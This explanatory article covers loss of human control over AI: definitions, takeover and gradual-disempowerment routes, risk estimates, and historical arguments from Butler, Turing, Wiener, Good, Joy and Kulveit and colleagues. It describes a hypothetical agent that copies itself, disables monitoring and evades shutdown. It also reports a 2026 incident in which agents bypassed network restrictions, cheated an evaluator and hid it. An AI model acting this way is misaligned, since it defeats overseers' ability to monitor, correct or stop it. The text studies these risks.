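# Loss of human control as machines take over decisions and work, and expert estimates of the risk

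## What losing control to AI means, and what a risk estimate measures

People lose control over artificial intelligence (AI) when they can no longer steer or stop the AI systems that shape their lives, and cannot easily regain that power. Researchers, governments and AI companies discuss this as a possible result of building machines that can do most human work and then depending on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review advised by more than 100 experts, notes that some experts think such scenarios are implausible, while others think human extinction is a plausible outcome (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). People on both sides often state their view as a number, such as "a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe", but two people who give the same number may have different events in mind.

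### AGI, delegation and control

Many of these discussions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Sources differ on how capable an AI must be to qualify. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. These include writing, programming and data analysis but not physical tasks, so a system could meet their definition without being able to do physical work such as bricklaying.

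Delegation means giving a machine a decision or task that a person used to make or do. The person may keep the power to overrule the machine or give that up too. A doctor who checks a scan after software has marked the suspicious spots has delegated part of the search. If a bank's software refuses loans and no employee can reverse a refusal, the bank has delegated the decision and given up the power to overrule it. Many arrangements fall between these two, with a reviewer who is allowed to overrule the machine but doesn't have time to.

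*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A passenger might tell a driverless taxi to get to the airport as fast as possible. Under *explicit* control, the taxi obeys literally and breaks the speed limit. Under *implicit* control, it applies common sense and stays within the law. Under *intention-based* control, it works out what the passenger wants, and if the flight has moved to another airport, it drives there. Under *delegated* control, it acts without instruction on its own estimate of what the passenger would approve of, and arrives at the door because there is a flight in the passenger's calendar. Literal obedience is unsafe, and full delegation gives up control. Between the two, the more freedom the system has to interpret an order, the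 harder its behaviour is to predict.

Control is also different from alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Uuk and colleagues point out that developers keep control of a system that is perfectly aligned with them, but might also control a misaligned system through monitoring and restrictions.

### What counts as loss of control

Official bodies define loss of control differently. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The UN General Assembly's 40-member expert panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives a different definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

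| Source | Who loses control | What they can no longer do | Must it be hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Everyone | Control one or more general-purpose AI systems | Yes: regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" |
| EU Code of Practice | Humans | Reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Humans | Reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | No |
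| Uuk and colleagues | The developers | Reliably predict or steer the system | No |

Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on the definition, as a case from 2026 shows. Between May and July, according to the UN panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that were meant to be separate. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little or no human oversight.) The agents cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Because the activity was then halted, it does not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but by the panel's own definition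 it arguably was loss of control while it lasted. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale from Stix and colleagues that can cover such cases. On this scale, "deviation" is mild and easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control is severe but still easy to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is both severe and hard to interrupt.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that describing cases like this one as "loss of control" presents a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and sidelines ordinary corporate liability. The panel concedes part of this, since its default interpretation of the incident is neglected cybersecurity practice. Both readings can be true, because a company can be liable for what its agents did even if the agents were pursuing a goal that nobody gave them.

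### Three routes

**Abrupt takeover** is a fast loss of control in which AI systems act against people to gain power. Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its data centres, with permission to rent computers and change security settings, and training has left the agent with a goal its developers did not intend. The agent copies itself to rented machines and disables the monitoring that would reveal the copies. When staff try to shut it down, they cannot reach every copy. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would allow such a scenario: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access to do so. Without the permission to rent computers, this particular scenario would not occur.

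**Gradual disempowerment** is a loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI, without any sudden seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version, in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, employers use it in place of people, and people without economically viable jobs cannot afford what they need to survive. This can happen without any AI disobeying anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose power without AI gaining it, and gives two smaller cases: workers whose skills decay after long use of AI assistance, and organisations that cut staff in the false belief that AI can replace them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points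 out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

**Rule by a small group** is the route in which a few people use AI to dominate everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police, tax collectors and clerks, who can refuse orders. If a president replaced most of them with AI systems controlled only by the presidential office, a general strike would no longer halt the state, and no army officer would be left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The AI systems in this case are aligned and under control, and the danger comes from the person who controls them. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* excludes this case because it covers only systems outside *anyone's* control. The result is the same for nearly all the population, who cannot steer or stop the systems that govern them. Bengio and colleagues consider a related possibility, in which someone designs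 or instructs an AI system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe people should have less control. They consider it very uncertain how common such motives are.

### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* instead sorts scenarios by whether the AI itself works against oversight. In *active* loss of control, the AI does so, for instance by concealing its actions or resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss of control, as the 2026 edition defines it, people use AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions of society, that their control weakens. In the 2025 edition's account of passive loss of control, as Uuk and colleagues restate it, competitive pressure and strong trust in AI lead people to delegate important decisions, the decisions become more complex or opaque, and effective oversight becomes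 impractical or impossible.

The definition of the general term has changed too. The 2025 edition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* also quotes, required "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 glossary keeps that phrase, but the chapter on loss of control now uses "extremely costly or impossible", which also covers cases where people could regain control, but only with terrible losses.

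Abrupt takeover is an active loss of control, while gradual disempowerment is mostly passive. Active loss of control can also be gradual, because an AI system could undermine its overseers over years. Rule by a small group fits neither label well, because the owners still control the machines and the population has lost its power to other people, whether or not it ever relied on AI.

The 2026 chapter on loss of control covers active scenarios and mentions passive ones only in a footnote, which refers the reader to a separate chapter on human autonomy. That chapter is largely about individuals, including their skills, their habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked, and their attachment to chatbots. Bengio and colleagues add there that such effects could accumulate across society, but they call the possibility highly speculative. Uuk and colleagues exclude passive and delegated pathways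 from their review. Findings about "loss of control" from either source are therefore mainly about machines that work against their overseers, and mostly don't cover gradual loss of control.

### What a probability of catastrophe is

A probability of AI catastrophe is a "subjective probability", meaning that it expresses how confident a person is, given the evidence and arguments they have. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down next year by counting how many houses burned down in the past, but nobody has a record of past civilisations that built AGI.

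Such a number can be read as a betting price. Someone who puts an event at 10 per cent should think £10 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens. (This doesn't work for human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect.) Degrees of belief also have to obey the rules of probability. A person cannot consistently give 5 per cent to extinction and 3 per cent to "extinction or permanent disempowerment", because the second event includes the first. But these estimates cannot be tested against results as weather forecasts can. One can check a forecaster by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days with a 10 per cent forecast of rain. There is no similar record of forecasts and outcomes for the end of human control, and a safe century would not show whether 1 per cent or 30 per cent was the better estimate.

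A probability differs from both a grade for evidence and a risk. Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase they use to describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a small chance of an enormous harm can be a large risk.

Four things fix what an estimate means: the event, the time span, the conditions assumed, and whose belief it is.

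A risk estimate depends most obviously on which event the forecaster is asked about. Suppose a forecaster gives 2 per cent to AI causing human extinction, 3 per cent to AI causing mass death from which humanity recovers, and 10 per cent to people surviving but permanently losing power to AI. With these same beliefs, she would answer 2 per cent if asked about extinction, 5 per cent if asked about mass death including extinction, and 12 per cent if asked about existential catastrophe, which means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The last figure includes permanent disempowerment but excludes a disaster from which humanity fully recovers.

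The time span of an estimate can matter even more. If the chance of catastrophe is a steady 0.5 per cent a year, the chance is about 5 per cent over ten years and about 39 per cent over a hundred.

A risk estimate also depends on its conditions. A *conditional* probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, and that catastrophe would follow with 20 per cent probability if it did. They can correctly give the risk as 20 per cent if AGI arrives by then, or as 10 per cent overall, provided that AGI is the only source of danger. Unstated conditions cause more trouble, because an estimate may assume that governments do nothing new, or it may already allow for the efforts people will make once they are frightened.

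A risk estimate may express the belief of one person, of a panel that someone selected, or of whichever members of a profession answered an email. A single person may have two estimates, one from their own reasoning and another that also gives weight to the views of informed people who disagree.

Such an estimate is informally called p(doom). The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum of the "rationalist" community. It became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of the risks. The term does not specify what counts as "doom", by when, or on what assumptions.

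### Averaging the answers

When many people estimate a risk, a report usually gives one figure for the group, and that figure can depend heavily on which average the report uses. Suppose five experts answer 0, 1, 5, 20 and 90 per cent. The median, the middle answer when they are listed in order, is 5 per cent. The mean, the sum divided by the number of answers, is 116 ÷ 5 = 23.2 per cent, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the most worried expert answered 50 instead of 90, the mean would drop to 15.2 per cent and the median would stay at 5.

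Neither the median nor the mean is the correct figure. The median is the middle expert's answer, however far away the others are. The mean gives every answer equal weight, which is reasonable for someone who has no idea which of the five to trust, but one extreme answer can change it a lot. In surveys of AI researchers, too, the mean is well above the median. Both averages also hide the fact that these five people disagree almost completely, which is the most informative thing about them.

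### Losing control without dying

People can lose control of AI and survive. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), even cases where regaining control is impossible will not always end in extinction or catastrophe, and may instead lead to a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity, with no end in sight. AI could also, in principle, contribute to a catastrophe without anyone losing control of it. For example, a terrorist could use an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that kills millions of people.

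An estimate of deaths therefore does not measure loss of control. It includes some disasters in which people remained in charge of their machines, and it leaves out every outcome in which people survive but lose control. It is the poorest guide to gradual disempowerment and rule by a small group, since neither has to kill anyone. A forecaster could be certain that people will live long, comfortable lives under machines they cannot overrule, and still truthfully put the chance of mass death from AI at zero.

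## The older argument that dependence on machines ends in machine control

The idea that people could live comfortably under machines they cannot overrule is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler proposed it in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good returned to it in the early decades of computing. In 2000 the software engineer Bill Joy gave a wide audience a version detailed enough to test step by step.

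### From Butler to Good

Butler wrote four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and he treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He argued that machines evolve because people keep and improve the ones that serve them best, much as natural selection works on animals. The letter is partly a joke (Butler imagines a "fertile union between two steam engines"), but it makes a real argument that more people every day spend their lives tending machines, and that in time people will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and wrote that if this was already impossible, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

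The letter later became a chapter of Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. Turing cited the novel in a talk of about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, and extended the argument to machines that think. He argued that such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon outstrip people, who should then expect them to take control. In a 1951 BBC broadcast, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but that they would still feel humbled as a species. Turing liked to provoke, and scholars still disagree about how seriously he meant this. He did not explain how machines that were cleverer than people would come to control them.

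Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes one way people could lose control even of machines less intelligent than themselves. A machine may act so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. To control a machine, people need information as well as the power to act. Wiener compared operators without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. Operators with a working off switch may not know when to use it. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

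Wiener also thought that people want a machine to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient, as slaveholders wanted of a slave, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated the actions of a duller Roman master. He already had a small example of machines surpassing their makers, since checkers programs with 10 to 20 hours of training could beat the people who had programmed them.

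In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher David Chalmers treats this reasoning as the basic argument for what people now call the singularity. It also removes the reassurance in Butler's letter that machines would go on needing people to make more machines. Good was hopeful, and even thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Later quotations often omit his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

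### Joy and the Kaczynski passage

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) described how he came across the argument. In 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quoted a passage about a future in which machines do all the work. The book doesn't reveal until the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wrote the passage.

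Over 17 years, Kaczynski murdered three people with bombs and wounded many others, including Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. The passage comes from a manifesto that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published under duress, in the hope of ending the bombings. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but Joy saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and felt he had to confront it. The argument's soundness does not depend on who wrote it, and none of its steps justifies violence.

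The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that "sensationalists", or perhaps the business rivals of Joy's employer, Sun Microsystems, had pounced on the Kaczynski quotation. Joy mainly feared things that copy themselves, such as engineered organisms, microscopic machines and robots, rather than dependence. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, they can multiply out of control. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies.

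Joy found a similar argument, based on competition instead of dependence, in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

Joy also quoted two early estimates of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy gave no time span for either estimate, and both cover dangers other than AI. He pointed out that they also exclude horrid outcomes short of extinction. They therefore do not measure the risk of humans ending up like Butler's horses and dogs.

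### The argument in numbered steps

Kaczynski's passage starts from one assumption about what machines can do:

1. Machines become able to do everything better than people can, so human work is no longer necessary.

It then divides into two cases. If the machines make their own decisions:

2. People let machines make more and more decisions, because the results are better.
3. Society grows more complex, until people cannot competently make the decisions that keep it running.
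4. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.
5. So people have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, and the machines are in effective control.

If people keep control of the machines:

6. Control over the large systems belongs to a tiny elite.
7. Better techniques give this elite more power over everyone else.
8. The elite no longer needs anyone else's work.
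9. So the fate of everyone else depends on what the elite happens to want.

Kaczynski imagined several kinds of elite. A ruthless one might kill everyone else, and a more humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A kindly one would keep people fed, occupied and "treated" for any dissatisfaction, and they might be happy but would not be free.

The opening assumption is stronger than necessary. Machines could end up in control if they were better than people only at the decisions that keep food, power and money moving, even if people still wrote better songs. An elite could do without everyone else once machines replaced the workers whose refusal could bring it down, such as soldiers, police and farm workers, even if some nurses and violinists were still human.

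It is plausible that people will hand over decisions to machines that get better results (step 2), but what counts as "better" depends on who is measuring. The software in Wiener's factory was very good if measured only by how well it made bottles. People may also delegate to a slightly worse machine because it is cheaper, and they may refuse to delegate where they care about who decides as well as about the outcome. For example, many people would not want a machine to replace a jury even if it made fewer mistakes.

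The claim that decisions become too complex for people (step 3) conflates making a decision with judging it. A patient who could not perform an operation can still choose the surgeon, ask for a second opinion and notice afterwards if the operation failed. People can oversee decisions they could not make themselves, provided that they can see the results and reverse mistakes. Wiener's point about speed matters here because fast decisions leave people no time to judge them. The claim is strongest for decisions that are made quickly, have slow or hidden effects, and cannot be undone.

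### Does dependence mean subordination?

People can depend on a technology without being controlled by it. Many people would die if a large city lost electricity for several months, but the power grid doesn't govern the city. People decide what to use the power for, and engineers can replace the grid one power station at a time. Butler's test fails because it treats dependence as control. He took the impossibility of destroying all machines as proof that people serve them, but by that test people would also serve their crops, since abolishing farming would cause mass starvation.

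Markets are a harder case. Prices and wages emerge from millions of transactions, and they determine who can afford a house or which town loses its factory, though nobody decides these outcomes. A government that tries to leave the world market suffers heavy economic losses. So people already depend on a system that produces results no one chose and that they cannot simply switch off. Some would call that subordination, and for them the argument about machines describes more of the same.

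But markets consist of people. Workers can strike, customers can stop buying and voters can demand regulation, and markets have to respond because they cannot run without people. One-sided dependence gives power to the side that is needed. Butler expected machines to treat their keepers kindly because each needed the other. Once machines can maintain and build themselves, as the first step of the argument assumes, they no longer need the people who still depend on them.

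The argument therefore has to assume more than people's inability to live without their machines. It must also assume that the machines make important choices, that people cannot correct those choices without bringing down the whole system, and that the system can run without human cooperation. These assumptions make it much more plausible that dependence would lead to subordination, but they describe machines further from those that exist now.

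### When switching off stops being an option

A working off switch can be useless if people depend heavily on the system it controls. If they know how much damage would come from switching the system off and from leaving it on, they will switch it off only when leaving it on would do more. As they come to depend on the system, switching it off would do more damage, so they will put up with worse decisions before they act.

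Suppose a town lets software run its waterworks. In the first year, the old operators could take over within a day, at a cost of £1 million. By the twentieth year, nobody knows how to run the plant by hand, and switching the software off would leave the town without safe water for a month, at a cost of £100 million. If a fault were going to cause £20 million of damage unless the software was switched off, the town would switch it off in the first year. In the twentieth it would leave it on, even though the switch still works and the software has done nothing to prevent its use.

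People lose the practical option to switch a machine off, then, when doing so would cause more harm than leaving it on is likely to cause. This usually happens gradually, and people can slow it down. The town could keep a few trained operators and hold a manual drill every year. But it would pay for this every year and might need it only once in thirty, and a neighbouring town that skipped the drills would have lower water bills.

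Kaczynski also left out the possibility of replacement. The town may be unable to shut down its software but still able to install a rival product while the old one keeps running, as people routinely do with parts of the electricity grid. An argument for permanent loss of control has to rule out replacement as well as shutdown. Replacement would not help if every available product made the same kind of decision, or if people could no longer tell which product was better. This is a demanding condition, and Kaczynski does not argue for it in the passage.

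### Would control pass to a few?

In the other case, where people keep control, the weakest step is the claim that control belongs to a tiny elite. Kaczynski said this was already so and gave no further argument. In a democracy, millions of people have some say over large systems through elections, courts and share ownership, and they could try to secure that say before their work loses its value. People can also have political power when nobody needs their work. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, but politicians fear losing their votes.

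Pensioners, however, live among people who work, and the officials who enforce their rights are human and could refuse an order to ignore those rights. If machines did the enforcing, votes would matter only to the extent that whoever controlled the machines chose to respect them. People whose work is no longer needed might therefore lose political power too, though this is uncertain.

The two cases can also merge, because keeping control in the hands of a few people could lead to humans losing it. A ruler who controls all the machines is as tempted as everyone else to accept their advice, because it brings better results. After some years the ruler may be in the position of Wiener's Roman master, who is formally in command but in practice does what the slave suggests.

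### Brown and Duguid's reply

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accused Joy of "tunnel vision", meaning that he forecast from the technology alone, as if society would not change. They cited several failed forecasts. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household nuclear power. In 1974 experts still expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. The economist Thomas Malthus calculated around 1800 that population would be 256 times larger by 2000, but it grew about sixfold.

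Brown and Duguid argued that technology and society shape each other. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protests, boycotts and regulation stopped much of it. The company Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn that then cost it hundreds of millions. Institutions are often slow, which Brown and Duguid thought useful when the danger is speed. Where old institutions fail, people invent new ones, as Americans did in the early twentieth century with antitrust laws and many new associations. As a last resort against viruses, computer users can disconnect from the network or shut the machine down.

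This is a good objection to Kaczynski's passage, although Brown and Duguid did not direct it at that passage. His account of the drift into dependence includes no regulators, courts or trade unions, only people who let it happen. Defenders of the argument have to explain why none of these institutions would step in. The usual explanation is competition, which Kulveit and colleagues apply to the economy, culture and the state in their modern version of the argument.

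Brown and Duguid were replying to Joy's fear that self-copying technology would destroy humanity, and they mention Kaczynski only in a note, as an example of a dangerous loner. Their last resort is to shut the technology down, which dependence makes too harmful to do. In another note, they acknowledge that rich societies had become "remarkably dependent" on fragile computer networks, but they set this aside because a threat to networks is not a threat to human existence. Most network failures do not threaten human existence, but that does not answer the argument that dependence leads to machine control.

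Their example, modified food, is also easier to refuse than machines that make decisions. Shoppers who refused modified corn could buy ordinary corn at little cost, whereas a company that refuses useful software may lose its customers. Institutions can slow the shift to machine decisions only if they remain independent of it, and a regulator that relies on AI to read company reports and draft its rulings has become part of that shift.

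Brown and Duguid's doubts about machines have not held up well. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language, common sense or learning ability of a five-year-old. They also cited a conference in 2000 where robotics experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale from zero to five. Chatbots now converse fluently on almost any subject. Forecasters can be too confident about what machines will never do, as well as about what they will soon do.

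Brown and Duguid's best point may be that a successful warning can look wrong, because if Joy frightens people into acting, the disaster does not happen. Warnings work well when people can see the danger while there is still time to act, but less well when each step looks like an improvement. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He was talking about humans merging with robots and meant to be reassuring, but getting used to each change is also how people would drift into dependence. Brown and Duguid do show that this drift is not inevitable, and they never claimed that society's defences guarantee a secure future.

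### Which steps need a machine with goals

People often reply to warnings about AI that machines don't want anything. To see how much of the argument this reply defeats, we can define a machine as having *goals of its own* if it steers towards outcomes its operators did not choose and works around the operators when they get in the way.

| Step | Does it need a machine with goals of its own? |
|---|---|
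| Machines outperform people | No, only skill |
| People hand over decisions | No, people do this for their own reasons |
| Decisions become too complex for people | No |
| Switching off becomes ruinous | No, although a machine with goals might hasten it |
| Machines are in effective control | Only if "control" means pursuing an aim of the machine's own |
| A small elite keeps control | No, the machines must obey the elite |
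| The elite gains more power over others | No |
| The elite no longer needs other people's work | No |
| Everyone else depends on the elite's wishes | No, the goals that matter are the elite's |

Kaczynski said explicitly that he was not suggesting that people would deliberately hand over power or that machines would wilfully seize it. Machines' goals matter far more to an abrupt takeover than to a gradual loss of control through dependence. They could still speed up the gradual loss, because a machine that aimed to stay switched on would have a reason to make itself hard to replace.

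Machines without goals can have "effective control" only in the sense that their outputs determine what happens and people cannot in practice change those outputs. People would then have lost control, but they would not necessarily be harmed. If the machines' decisions stayed good, people might be safe and prosperous. Whether they had still lost something important depends on the value of freedom, and Butler's cheerful tone and Kaczynski's disgust suggest opposite answers.

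The argument establishes harm only with the added assumption that the machines' decisions will at some point go wrong for people and that nobody will be able to correct them. A bad instruction would be enough to make the decisions go wrong, as in Wiener's bottle factory, where the software had no goals of its own and did exactly what its programmers had told it to do. The owner could stop the line once he saw the unsold bottles, but people who relied on such a system for their food might have to leave it running.

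## The argument that humans could lose influence gradually

A modern version of the argument starts with the institutions that Kaczynski left out. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to function. If AI did the work instead, an economy or a government could continue, and even grow, while what people wanted mattered less and less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also made the argument to machine-learning researchers in *Position*, at one of the field's main conferences.

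### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want, which is a wider use of the word than making an AI system do what its developers intend. They call alignment "explicit" when people maintain it on purpose, by voting, boycotting a company or giving to a cause. The rest is "implicit" and comes about because institutions need people's labour, thought and consent, and so have to keep them fed, educated and reasonably willing. They think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

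A cup of coffee is an example of the implicit kind. Someone in a rich country can buy one even if nobody involved cares about them. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply the coffee because they want to be paid, and the customer can afford it because an employer wants the customer's work.

AI could weaken both kinds of alignment by replacing people's labour and thought. Where an institution already rewards something harmful to people, AI might also pursue that reward more effectively than people did. Institutions influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. Eventually, people would be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might even be unable to keep themselves alive.

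The premise that institutions are "fairly aligned" to begin with is vague. The authors explain in a footnote that they do not mean completely or in every instance, but they offer no measure. The argument needs only the weaker premise that relying on people has limited how badly institutions treat them. States have seized property and committed genocide, yet even the worst of them relied on people, who kept some influence and whose basic needs a state could not neglect indefinitely without collapsing.

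### The economy

People influence an economy as workers and as customers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output is paid to workers. Companies therefore have to attract both workers and customers, which is why strikes and boycotts can put pressure on them.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. A calculator did the sum, but a person had to know which sum to do. If AI can do both, there may be nothing left over for the person. An employer facing a strike could replace the strikers with software, and people who lost their pay would have less to spend, so they would lose influence as workers and as customers at the same time. (How far pay would fall is a matter for economic models.)

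Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand over decisions as well as tasks. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Once an AI system has been trained, a company can run more copies for the cost of the computers, whereas a new accountant takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes for people, but few such rules apply to software. Expecting a job to be automated can also help bring that about, because students and employers stop investing in training for it and soon there are fewer competent people to hire.

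Competition doesn't force every handover, though. A supermarket whose new purchasing software loses money can go back to human buyers, and a company with a patent or loyal customers can survive some inefficiency for years. Governments can also prevent some kinds of competition. Regulators forbid all airlines to fly passengers without pilots, so no airline can undercut its rivals that way. The pressure is strong only where unsupervised AI beats supervised AI by a margin that matters to customers or investors, and where no rule binds every competitor. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the more valuable a forbidden practice is, the more companies gain by getting round the rule, and that countries compete too. This is plausible, but much of their argument depends on how far unsupervised AI outperforms supervised AI, which they do not estimate.

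Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now, through owning shares, redistribution or a universal basic income, but they control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities in a rich economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose that people's total income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. Their share of the economy falls to a fiftieth of what it was, but if bread costs the same as before, they can buy twice as much, so their disempowerment is only relative. If competition for land and energy makes bread ten times as expensive, they can buy only a fifth as much as before, and their disempowerment is absolute.

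Owning shares may not protect people from relative or absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that ownership does not preserve power when technology changes quickly, as when English landowners lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. But many of those landowners stayed rich for generations, so they are a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

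Whether relative disempowerment would be a catastrophe is also debatable. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, because people could no longer direct resources to ends they had chosen. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in a profile also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, takes the problem seriously but notes that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management. A forecaster who regards that as a good future will give a lower probability of existential catastrophe than one who doesn't, even if both expect the same events.

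### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices, values and every form of art and media. They treat these as spreading from person to person and competing for followers. A recipe spreads because it feeds people. A cult that tells its members to stop eating may also spread for a while, but it soon ends because its members die. Harmful ideas have always needed living believers, which has limited the damage they could do. People also steer culture deliberately through what they teach, publish, criticise and give their attention to.

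AI could replace people as authors, as the editors who decide what others see, and eventually as part of the audience. People have reasons to welcome this. An AI companion can be more patient than most friends, and an AI tutor is cheaper than a human one. People who avoid AI may be excluded from conversations that everyone else has through it. As AI takes over these roles, human attention and taste would have less effect on which ideas survive. An idea could spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, even if it didn't benefit people.

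Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and occasionally hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, and it is weak evidence for a culture that no longer needs people, since people spread it because they found it funny or disturbing.

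A separate worry is that AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise existing ones. It took people years to learn to distrust spam emails and to recognise social media addiction.

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists are flourishing with modern tools, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people either cannot understand the culture around them or are so thoroughly manipulated by it that their own judgement no longer counts.

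Culture is the hardest of the three cases to assess, because it also shapes what people want. Someone who comes to prefer an AI companion to human friends is getting what they want, so calling this a loss requires some standard other than their own preference. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but say one can still ask how a culture affects people's welfare.

### The state

Besides soldiers and officials, governments need taxpayers and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced. Historians have linked the spread of public education and political rights to this need.

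Suppose a democratic country raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on people's pay. Over thirty years, AI companies take over most of its economy. The government now raises £200 billion a year, £180 billion from those companies and £20 billion from taxes on pay. AI systems assess taxes, award pensions, draft laws and watch for unrest. At the start, a month-long general strike would have cost the government up to four-fifths of that month's revenue and closed its offices. Thirty years later, the same strike would cost it at most a tenth, and its offices would stay open.

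A government can have good reasons for each step in handing its work to AI. AI administrators work around the clock, take no bribes and build no power bases of their own, and a country that refused them might fall behind its rivals. Crime may be lower and public services better. Kulveit and colleagues write that relative disempowerment in the state could look efficient and even benevolent. Disempowerment becomes absolute when the state starts to treat people as a nuisance to manage and they cannot do anything about it.

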